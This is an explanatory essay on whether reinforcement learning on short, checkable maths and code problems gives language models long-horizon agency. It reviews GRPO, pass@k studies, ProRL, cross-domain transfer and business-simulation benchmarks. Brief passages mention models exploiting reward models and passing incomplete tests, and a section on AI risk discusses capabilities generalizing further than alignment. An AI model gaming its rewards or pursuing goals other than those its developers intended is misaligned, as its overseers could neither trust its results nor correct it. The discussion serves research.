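# Whether reinforcement learning on short, checkable tasks produces long-horizon, open-ended agency

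## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since 2024, the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have applied RL on a large scale to mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer program can check. They also want models that can carry out projects that take weeks or months. Researchers disagree about how much training on short problems helps with that.

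Two examples show how far short, checkable tasks are from long-horizon, open-ended work. The first is a competition problem that *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes among its examples of training data. Positive numbers a₁, a₂, …, aₙ add up to 17, and Sₙ is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + aₖ²) for k from 1 to n. Exactly one n makes Sₙ a whole number, and the task is to find it. A model writes a few pages of working and puts a number in a box, and within seconds a program compares that number with the right answer, 12.

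The other task is to run a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers, some of whom work against it, and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. A bad order in March may do no visible harm until June. In *Vending-Bench*, the paper on the first version of the test, Backlund and Petersson (2025) call each sub-task very simple, but they found that performance often deteriorated over long runs. The question is whether practice on boxed answers makes a model any better at running this business.

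### Episodes and rewards

An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* explains that RL alternates between two operations. The current model produces a batch of episodes, and then an algorithm uses their scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. For the competition problem, an episode is one written solution. In an agent task, the model acts through tools and sees the results, so an episode contains many rounds of action and response. The environment, such as a code repository or a shop's stockroom, changes along the way.

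An outcome reward is a score given only at the end of an episode, for the result. Dense rewards come often within an episode, or after very short episodes, so that feedback soon follows each action. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) write the general case as a function that gives one reward for completing the task, another for progress at a particular step, and zero otherwise. Without the reward for progress, nearly every action in a long episode earns zero. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, criticizes existing methods for this problem, describing the training signal from outcome-only rewards as highly sparse.

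For the vending business, an outcome reward would be a single number for a year of decisions. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which decisions deserve credit for that number. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, points out that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A training algorithm that receives only the final balance has the same problem. A reward for each day's profit would give faster feedback, but it would also favour a model that stops buying stock, because purchases reduce that day's cash.

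RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL in which a program, such as an answer checker or a test suite, gives the score. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models. RLVR keeps the objective of an earlier method, RL from human feedback, but replaces the reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, with a checking function. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where this is possible: mathematics, code with unit tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games with a winner. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had observed that models learn to exploit them in large training runs. Checking programs have weaknesses too, for instance when wrong code passes an incomplete set of tests.

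The definition of RLVR doesn't require tasks to be short. The bank balance of a simulated business and the result of a long chess game are both verifiable rewards. But short tasks take far less time and compute to repeat, and the standard algorithms depend on repetition.

### Eight attempts at one problem

Group-relative training, of which the best-known form is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the problem about Sₙ and three of them end with 12. A correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the group's mean is 3/8, or 0.375. In the formula that DeepSeek-AI gives, each attempt i then receives an advantage:

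Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. A correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The update makes the text of the three correct attempts more likely and the text of the five wrong ones less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep the change small. One caps the gain from shifting an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

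If only one of the eight attempts were correct, it would get about +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on the update. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the update makes no attempt more or less likely.

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so the update reinforces a useless page of algebra in a correct solution along with the step that solved the problem. It also discourages a good idea in a solution that has a slip in its last line. The method still works because good steps appear more often in correct solutions, and the accidents average out over a great many attempts. A laboratory can run that many attempts at mathematics problems, but a single comparison of this kind for the vending business would require eight complete simulated years.

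### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model of this type, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) credits a large-scale RL algorithm that improves the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on a single try, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not list the training tasks, and *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), an outside analysis, noted that the exact details were not public. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, guesses in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that OpenAI used particular problems with known answers and hoped the model would improve on others too.

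DeepSeek-AI disclosed much more in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero directly from a base model (the model before the RL run), using rule-based rewards in mathematics, code and logic. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released model, R1, went through further stages, including training on about 800,000 worked examples and, near the end, some RL on general requests with reward models. The worked examples averaged 1.0 rounds of conversation, which DeepSeek-AI warned might limit the model in longer exchanges. Such examples give a model almost no practice at acting, seeing what happens, and acting again.

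### What counts as a long task

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps, or the length of time, between its start and the result that matters. People count the steps differently. Zhang and colleagues treat a complete written answer as one action, so an episode with a single response has a horizon of 1, however long the answer is. Wolfe counts every token (a word or piece of a word) as an action, so a solution by R1-Zero could have up to 32,768 steps, and up to 65,536 later in training.

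A long derivation contains thousands of steps that depend on earlier ones, and an error on its first page can ruin the fifth. But nothing outside the text reacts to it, and the model receives a score only when it stops writing. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), by contrast, a model runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days to weeks, and the model cannot see how satisfied its customers are, so a mistake may first show up as cancellations long after the decision that caused it. Competitors and the wider economy change in the meantime. Strategic competence is the ability to choose and revise plans under such conditions, where the results of a choice are delayed and uncertain.

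METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, uses a related measure with a confusingly similar name, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour has even odds of completing tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may take ten minutes or all day. The measure reflects the amount of work in a task and doesn't require early choices to have late consequences. A task can take a person eight hours and still end in a test suite that passes or fails immediately.

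### Three changes that "transfer" can mean

When people ask whether the skills from mathematics and code transfer, they may have any of three changes in mind.

Transfer to another subject changes the content of a task but keeps its length and the way it is checked. For example, a model trained with RL on mathematics might answer a chemistry question with a known answer. This kind of transfer requires that RL has strengthened reasoning habits that are useful outside mathematics, rather than tricks for competition problems.

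Transfer to a longer task can keep the same subject and test of success. For example, a model trained to write a function in a minute might have to write a large program over a week, with a test suite used to check the result in both cases. Errors then have more time to build up, and the model must keep track of what it has already done.

One kind of transfer is to goals that no program can check, such as deciding whether a line of research deserves another year of work. An open-ended task has no fixed answer and no complete automatic test of success, but it can be short, like writing a poem.

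A result about one of these changes does not settle the others. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subject categories of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. This would show transfer across subjects only if the training had left those subjects out, and OpenAI did not say that it had. In the same announcement, human raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks. Neither result is evidence about running a business for a year. Vending-Bench 2 is a long task with an exact score, so a good result there would be evidence about handling long tasks. It would be much weaker evidence about running a real company whose owners care about things that an account balance doesn't measure.

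### The two positions

One answer to the question is the general-skills view, which holds that planning, error correction and persistence are the same skills in a proof as in a business, and that short tasks already teach them. On this view, a year-long task requires more of the same behaviour, and the model has already learned what it needs to know about suppliers or pricing from the text in its earlier training. The laboratories' own descriptions give the view some support. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through RL to recognize and correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one fails. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1-Zero began to recheck its work and explore alternatives without being shown how, and that its solutions grew longer as training went on. However, all the behaviour the two companies describe comes from reasoning within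 a single answer, and the dispute is over whether rechecking an equation and questioning a pricing plan are the same skill.

The long-run-training view holds that strategic competence must come from training on long-run outcomes. RL strengthens whatever raised the score. The score on a mathematics problem does not depend on saving cash for a bad month, or on dropping a plan after three weeks of ambiguous sales figures, so RL on such problems does not directly train a model to do either well. Textbook knowledge is not enough if the difficulty lies in acting on it day after day. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by the co-founder of Andon Labs, distinguishes keeping a business running from answering a question about how to run one.

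Supporters of this view can cite Chen and colleagues, who found that only three of the models they tested finished above the starting balance, even in their best runs, and that a fixed set of hand-written rules beat every model. This is evidence that the models lacked some ability in mid-2026, but it doesn't show which kind of training would supply it. Supporters of the general-skills view could answer that the models simply need to be better at the same things. Backlund and Petersson report that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has speculated that long-term coherence is what current models lack to be digital co-workers. This also fits either view, because it doesn't specify which kind of training would produce that coherence.

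If the general-skills view is right, more RL on short tasks should keep raising performance on long ones, even when training includes no long episodes. If the long-run-training view is right, those gains should stop while scores on mathematics and code keep rising. An intermediate view is also possible, in which short tasks teach the component skills and a modest amount of long training combines them.

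### Feedback from reality and AI risk

The dispute also bears on an argument about AI risk. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), claims that an AI system's capabilities will generalize further than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the aims its developers intended. He argues that a system can learn the same accurate and useful ways of thinking from many different training scenarios, while nothing of comparable strength pulls its objectives towards the ones people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Byrnes, attributes the difference to feedback: "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", but not at a goal that fits the training cases and departs from the intended one elsewhere. How strongly this argument applies to strategic ability depends on how quick and clear the feedback is. Proof-checking software rejects a faulty formal proof at once, whereas a bad strategy can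 take a year to fail, and then bad luck would explain the failure equally well. Byrnes observes that formal mathematics has an outside source of perfect judgment, while military strategy, law and running a business do not. If strategic competence has to come from such slow, sparse feedback, it may lag well behind mathematical skill, and the argument is weaker for the ability that worries people most. Soares would expect less of a lag, since humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Byrnes adds that people can improve their judgment of ideas with no outside check at all, as mathematicians did long before proof-checking software. Others, including Beren Millidge, reject the premise and expect alignment to generalize further than capabilities.

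## What training on mathematics and code changes in a model

Practice on math problems with checkable answers can help a model run a vending business only through what it changes in the model. Before RL starts, the model has already been through pre-training, where it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including worked mathematics, program code and a good deal of business advice. If its score rises after RL, then RL may either have given it an ability it lacked or made it do reliably what it could already do occasionally.

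Group-relative training seems to support the second explanation, because a solution has to appear in a group before the update can make it more likely. This isn't conclusive, because a run repeats the update many times, and a model that has changed slightly may start to find solutions it would almost never have produced at the beginning.

### Counting what a model can reach

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@1,000 comes closer to measuring what the model can reach at all. The team drew n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

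pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from those n are all wrong. n was 128 for most of the mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 for two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

Most of the tests compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and LLaMA-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on school and competition mathematics. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1). As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and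 no others. The pattern was much the same on code and picture-based problems.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while narrowing the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 80% of attempts but B in only 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model's pass@k | Pass@k after RL |
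|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 40% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

With a hundred attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B. The trained model usually solves A on its first try, and the other 99 attempts add very little.

Group-relative training can remove the model's ability to solve B in this way because correct answers to B are so rare in its samples. Only about 15% of the base model's groups of eight attempts at B include a correct one, so most groups on B have no effect on the update. About 83% of groups on A contain both right and wrong attempts, and these do affect the update. The model therefore learns mostly what works on A, and if B needs a different approach, that approach becomes rarer.

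Yue and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. Over 450 training steps, pass@1 on 821 unseen problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On MATH500, an easier set, pass@256 was one percentage point above the base model's after 150 steps and dropped below it only later.

A model with hundreds of attempts could sometimes reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25, so luck explains little there. Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the base model can already produce all of the trained model's reasoning. Part of the evidence for this is a test of how well the base model predicted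 the trained model's solutions, but the test covered only two AIME problems.

Two papers from 2026 found the same effect in other models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after RL, and found that the base model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, RL on the larger Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

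### A few decisions on each page

If RL mostly makes existing solutions more likely, it might need to change very little of what a model writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* by running a 4-billion-parameter base model and its RL-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed, and the base model generated the rest. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3% on its own, so those tokens recovered about 90% of the gain.

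The trained model began nearly every response with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so that part of the gain must come from abilities the base model already had.

The remainder is harder to reproduce. One simple account of RL is that it sharpens the base model's preferences, making likely text even likelier. The team imitated this with a sampling method that needs no training, but it gave no consistent gain on AIME. Using the base model's top choice where the base and trained models disagreed recovered only a small part of the benefit. So the trained model had learned which choice to make at certain points, and the team couldn't extract that information from the base model's existing preferences.

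The mixed system also kept much of the base model's variety. At 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model was within the margin of error. *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging* (2026) similarly reports that removing part of the weight change from RL preserved the average gain and improved results when many attempts were allowed. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured may be largely a side effect of current methods, which better ones could avoid.

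### ProRL and its re-examination

The best-known case for the other side is NVIDIA's 2025 work on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). Its developers argued that base models match RL-trained models at large k mainly in subjects that pre-training covered thoroughly, and that long RL on a wider range of tasks can add abilities elsewhere. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions and ran RL for about 3,000 steps. The later version used mathematics, code, science, instruction-following and logic puzzles. To keep the model from narrowing too early, the developers skipped groups in which every attempt had the same result, penalized drift from a reference copy of the model, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer one.

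In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined the resulting models question by question. Four of ProRL's eight authors were also on this team, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the findings. Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the benchmark. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model had solved at least once. Some of these changes must be due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts can easily fail to solve it in several thousand more, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

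Some of the improvements were still very large. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, which requires colouring connected points so that no neighbours match, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12% to 96%. The base model reached 100% when it had 2,048 attempts, so by the pass@k standard RL had added nothing. But for anyone who wants the puzzle solved, single-attempt accuracy is most of what matters. This is a general weakness of pass@k as a test of ability, since we wouldn't normally say that a person can prove a theorem if they succeed once in two thousand tries.

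ProRL kept its lead on three of the puzzle families up to the largest number of attempts the team showed, and 39 of its 48 newly solved questions were outside mathematics. These results are small in scale, but they fit the developers' argument about thinly covered subjects.

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's follow-up to ProRL, found that the ProRL recipe stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse. When the team raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512, scores started rising again. They attribute the stall and decline to correct options that no attempt samples, which can lose probability while the update reinforces others. In their simulation, this loss disappeared once the groups were large enough. In the example with two problems, 512 attempts at B would contain about ten correct ones, so nearly every group would have a correct attempt to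 reinforce. A higher average score could still come from selection, but the result suggests that small groups cause some of the apparent limits of RL.

### Training at the edge of what a model can do

Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what was in the pre-training text of most models, so it is hard to say whether an ability is new. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Every problem in pre-training took 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL to problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

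RL raised pass@1 on problems of 2 to 10 operations but did not change pass@128, regardless of which problems it trained on. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 points. These gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard, as one would expect if no attempt in a group ever succeeds.

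The team also changed the setting of the problems while keeping the arithmetic the same, for instance by replacing animals in a zoo with teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, RL on a mixture of both settings did not make the model competent in the new one. When simple two-operation examples in the new setting made up 1%, the model could handle even 20-operation problems in that setting after RL.

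Differences in the tasks tested account for much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which fill a large part of any modern model's pre-training, and found that reinforcement learning favored solutions the base model could already produce. ProRL's clearest additions came on unusual puzzles. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found both effects in the same run. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while a larger number became unsolvable. Updates from the hardest problems expanded the set of problems the model could solve, but updates from easier ones could shrink it. The controlled result, however, comes from tiny models doing arithmetic, and an extension from 10 operations to 20 is much smaller than an extension to a year of business decisions.

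Other kinds of training can also move a model beyond its starting point. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, raised pass@k at every k they tested. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried mid-training, a stage between pre-training and RL that continues ordinary text prediction on material chosen to prepare the model for RL. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Giving RL a larger share of that computation worked best on the hardest problems, while a small share worked best on problems only slightly beyond the pre-training range.

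### Checking, backtracking and subgoals

General work habits are more likely to transfer to running a vending business than solutions to particular problems are. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied four such habits: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. They used the number game Countdown, in which a player might have to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the solutions and counted how often each habit appeared.

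Two base models of the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After identical RL, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits more often than Llama before RL, and its scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common. To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers trained Llama on a small set of examples that showed the habits before starting RL. Llama then improved as much as Qwen, even when every example showed the habits but ended in a wrong answer. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless text didn't help.

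Models can also learn these habits from text before RL. Gandhi and colleagues found few examples of checking or backtracking in two large collections of mathematical web pages. They selected documents that contained the habits, rewrote them as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result, a tiny amount by pre-training standards. After RL, Llama again matched Qwen, while a version trained on mathematical text without the habits improved very little. R1-Zero's habit of rechecking its work may also have come from its base model's pre-training text.

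When Llama began with all four habits, RL on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened subgoal-setting and working backwards. Countdown puzzles are short enough to solve by trying combinations, so planning helps little there, though it matters a great deal for running a business for a year. Subgoal-setting survived in models whose examples had paired it with backtracking alone, so the loss isn't inevitable.

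Counting phrases can mismeasure a model's habits. Late in training, Qwen stopped announcing its checks and simply tried one combination after another, which a count of phrases would miss. A count can also credit a model with a useful habit it lacks. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that their RL-trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. When they made the base model write "Wait" according to a fixed rule, its accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The useful part of the habit is checking at the right time. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a classifier instructed to count a step as backtracking only if the model changes its approach, which is a better test than searching for particular words.

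### What this means for long tasks

If RL mostly selects, a model's ability to handle a year-long task depends heavily on its pre-training data. That data contains plenty of business advice, but probably far fewer complete records of someone running a shop, noticing an old mistake and changing the plan. The 1% result gives some reason for optimism, since RL may need only a small number of simple examples to build on. But the reward still determines which habits grow. Training on short problems strengthened checking and backtracking, two of the habits that supporters of the general-skills view rely on, but it weakened subgoal-setting, which supporters of the long-run-training view can cite.

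If RL builds new abilities, the choice of training tasks matters more. Zhang, Neubig and Yue got their gains by training on problems slightly beyond the model's existing ability, and the new ability was to solve longer problems of the same kind. On that evidence, more competition mathematics would mainly improve mathematical ability, and models would learn to handle longer projects by training on tasks that grow longer as they improve. Yue and colleagues, though sceptical about current RL, suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might give a model new experience that it doesn't get from producing single answers. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained only a small add-on to a model's weights in such environments and concluded that it had learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new knowledge of programming.

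## Transfer from mathematics and code to other subjects and to tool use

If RL mainly teaches a way of working, it should also help in subjects outside the training. A model that runs a vending business needs some finance and contract law, and it has to use a stock system and an email account instead of only writing out an answer. Changing the subject or the format doesn't in itself make a task longer. Several teams have studied these changes separately by training models on mathematics or code alone and then testing them on short tasks in other subjects, or on the same kind of question in a different format.

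### A survey of open models

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li et al., 2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models with public weights on twelve benchmarks, divided into three groups of four. The first group was mathematics. The second, "other reasoning", covered graduate-level science, programming, healthcare exams and planning. The third, "non-reasoning", covered following instructions, answering questions about a passage, spotting invented facts, and common sense about time.

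To compare models, they defined a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative gain in the other group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% of their starting value and its scores in the other group rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got worse outside mathematics.

Huan and colleagues conclude that most models that do well in mathematics fail to carry their gains to other domains. The failures were mostly on non-reasoning tasks, where ten of the 15 models with a listed transfer index had a negative one. On other reasoning tasks, 14 of the 15 had a positive index, though often a small one. All nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written solutions, got worse on non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six trained by RL improved.

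This comparison is flawed because the two groups had different starting points. All six RL models started from models that had only been pre-trained, while seven of the nine supervised models started from models already trained to follow instructions. On IFEval, a test of instruction following, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.0% and the base version 47.4%, so the supervised group had more instruction-following ability to lose.

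### The same problems taught in two ways

Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of RL and supervised fine-tuning, using Qwen3-14B-Base and the same set of 47,000 mathematics problems for both. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the smaller model learned to reproduce those with correct answers.

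| Benchmark (scores in %) | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA, healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
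| HaluEval, spotting invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning did about equally well in mathematics and science. RL's advantage came mostly from tasks on which supervised fine-tuning lowered performance. The clearest improvement from RL was in programming, where RL on mathematics alone raised the score by 11 points while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 8.

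In one example of the damage, Huan and colleagues asked both models for a resignation email. The RL model wrote it. The other model began to deliberate about what the user wanted, as its teacher would have done with a hard equation, and then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens. A version trained to imitate shorter solutions, without the long deliberation, scored no better on IFEval (41.4%) and learned much less mathematics.

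### Planning

Planning is the closest thing in these tests to running a business. ACPBench contains questions about actions and their effects in 13 standard planning problems, and Huan and colleagues used only the multiple-choice questions. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.7%. RL on mathematics raised this to 65.4%, and the two versions of supervised fine-tuning raised it to 68.6% and 69.3%. ACPBench was the only one of the twelve benchmarks on which supervised fine-tuning beat RL.

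The 55-point gain on ACPBench is probably weaker evidence that mathematics teaches planning than it appears. The starting score of 10.7% is lower than random guessing would earn on questions with four options, so the starting model was probably failing to give answers that the scoring program could read. Huan and colleagues' index magnifies the gain because it divides each gain by the starting score. ACPBench contributes almost nine-tenths of the RL model's total relative gain on other reasoning.

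The survey provides better evidence. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained on mathematics by RL, scored 86.1% on ACPBench, up from 42.1% for the model it started from, and the other five RL models also improved. Results were mixed for the models trained by imitation: OpenThinker2-32B rose from 72.1% to 83.2%, while S1.1-7B fell from 57.5% to 36.7%. But ACPBench only asks models to choose answers to questions about plans. Each question is a short task with an immediate score, and the model doesn't have to carry out a plan or recover from a bad choice.

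### Why RL might disturb a model less

The usual explanation for RL's advantage is the source of its training text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which uses a fixed set of answers written by someone else, with RL, which uses the model's own answers and is therefore called on-policy. A correct solution by another author may contain phrasing and habits that the model would almost never produce, and supervised fine-tuning, unlike RL, pushes the model towards all of them.

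Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this explanation. They measured how far training had moved a model with the KL divergence:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) · log[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the model before training, π is the model after it, x is a prompt, and the sum runs over the possible responses y. The result is zero if the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged it over prompts from the new task.

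Their simplest experiment trained a small network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. A network that already tends to call a certain picture 4 or 8 can earn the reward by doing so more often. Supervised labels might instead require a 0 for that picture, which is equally correct but takes a larger change. The network had also learned to recognize pictures of clothing, and the team measured how much of that skill it lost. A curve based on the KL divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in this forgetting, whichever method had caused it. The figure was 71% for language models with 3 billion parameters trained on mathematics, chemistry or tool use.

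They also tested the effect of the training text separately from that of the algorithm. When they chose supervised labels to keep the KL divergence as small as possible, the network forgot less than it did under RL. Supervised training on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. So RL protects old skills because its training text is close to what the model would have written anyway, and supervised training on similar text can protect them too. The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* similarly attributes transfer to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from rewards or from supervised learning.

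Huan and colleagues' own measurements mostly agree with this. On IFEval prompts, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after one of the two supervised runs. Their other measure, how far the model's internal activations move, fits less well. On non-reasoning tasks, it was 36.9 for the RL model and 38.2 for the model that imitated long solutions, although their average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%.

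This explanation accounts better for why a model keeps old skills than for why it gains new ones. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly level during RL. A small shift can explain why a model still follows instructions after training on 47,000 mathematics problems, but its improvement at programming needs another explanation.

### Where the gains stop

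*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that RL on one subject can harm performance on others, which suggests that on-policy training is not enough for transfer. The paper begins with an observational study comparing 18 open RL-trained models with the models they started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, code, and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", the paper's term for medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

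Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points on subjects that had been part of a model's RL training and fell by an average of 3.2 points on other subjects. Results varied widely between models. Twelve of the 18 models got worse on subjects outside their RL training, but eight also got worse on the subjects they had practised. The models came from different developers and were trained in different ways, so the survey does not show how much of this was due to RL.

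The pairs of subjects were more informative:

- Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code.
- Models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics.
- Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive tests.
- Models trained on knowledge-intensive subjects gained 21.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 in code, more than they gained in their own area.

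For the interventional study, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a different one of the three areas. RL on mathematics again helped with code, and this transfer was stronger and more consistent than transfer from code to mathematics. The mathematics and code models both got worse on knowledge-intensive questions. The model trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved in mathematics, stayed about level in code, and got worse on the medical, legal and financial tests.

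That last result is strange because the model's reward on its own training questions rose by 71%, so it did learn something, but what it learned didn't help with other questions of the same broad type. Similarly, the accuracy of Fino1-8B, a finance model in the survey, fell from 64% to 48% when checking claims against tables. For someone who wants a model to run a vending business, this is less encouraging than the failure of mathematics to transfer, since even practice on financial questions may not help with slightly different financial work.

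Hu and colleagues argue that gains carry over when two subjects require similar patterns of reasoning and can vanish when they don't. They collected Claude Sonnet 4.5's worked solutions to 1,470 tasks and had another model label each step as planning, setting up, executing, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps in each area, using a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. The measure was lowest between mathematics and code, at 0.18, compared with 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge-intensive subjects and 0.69 between code and those subjects.

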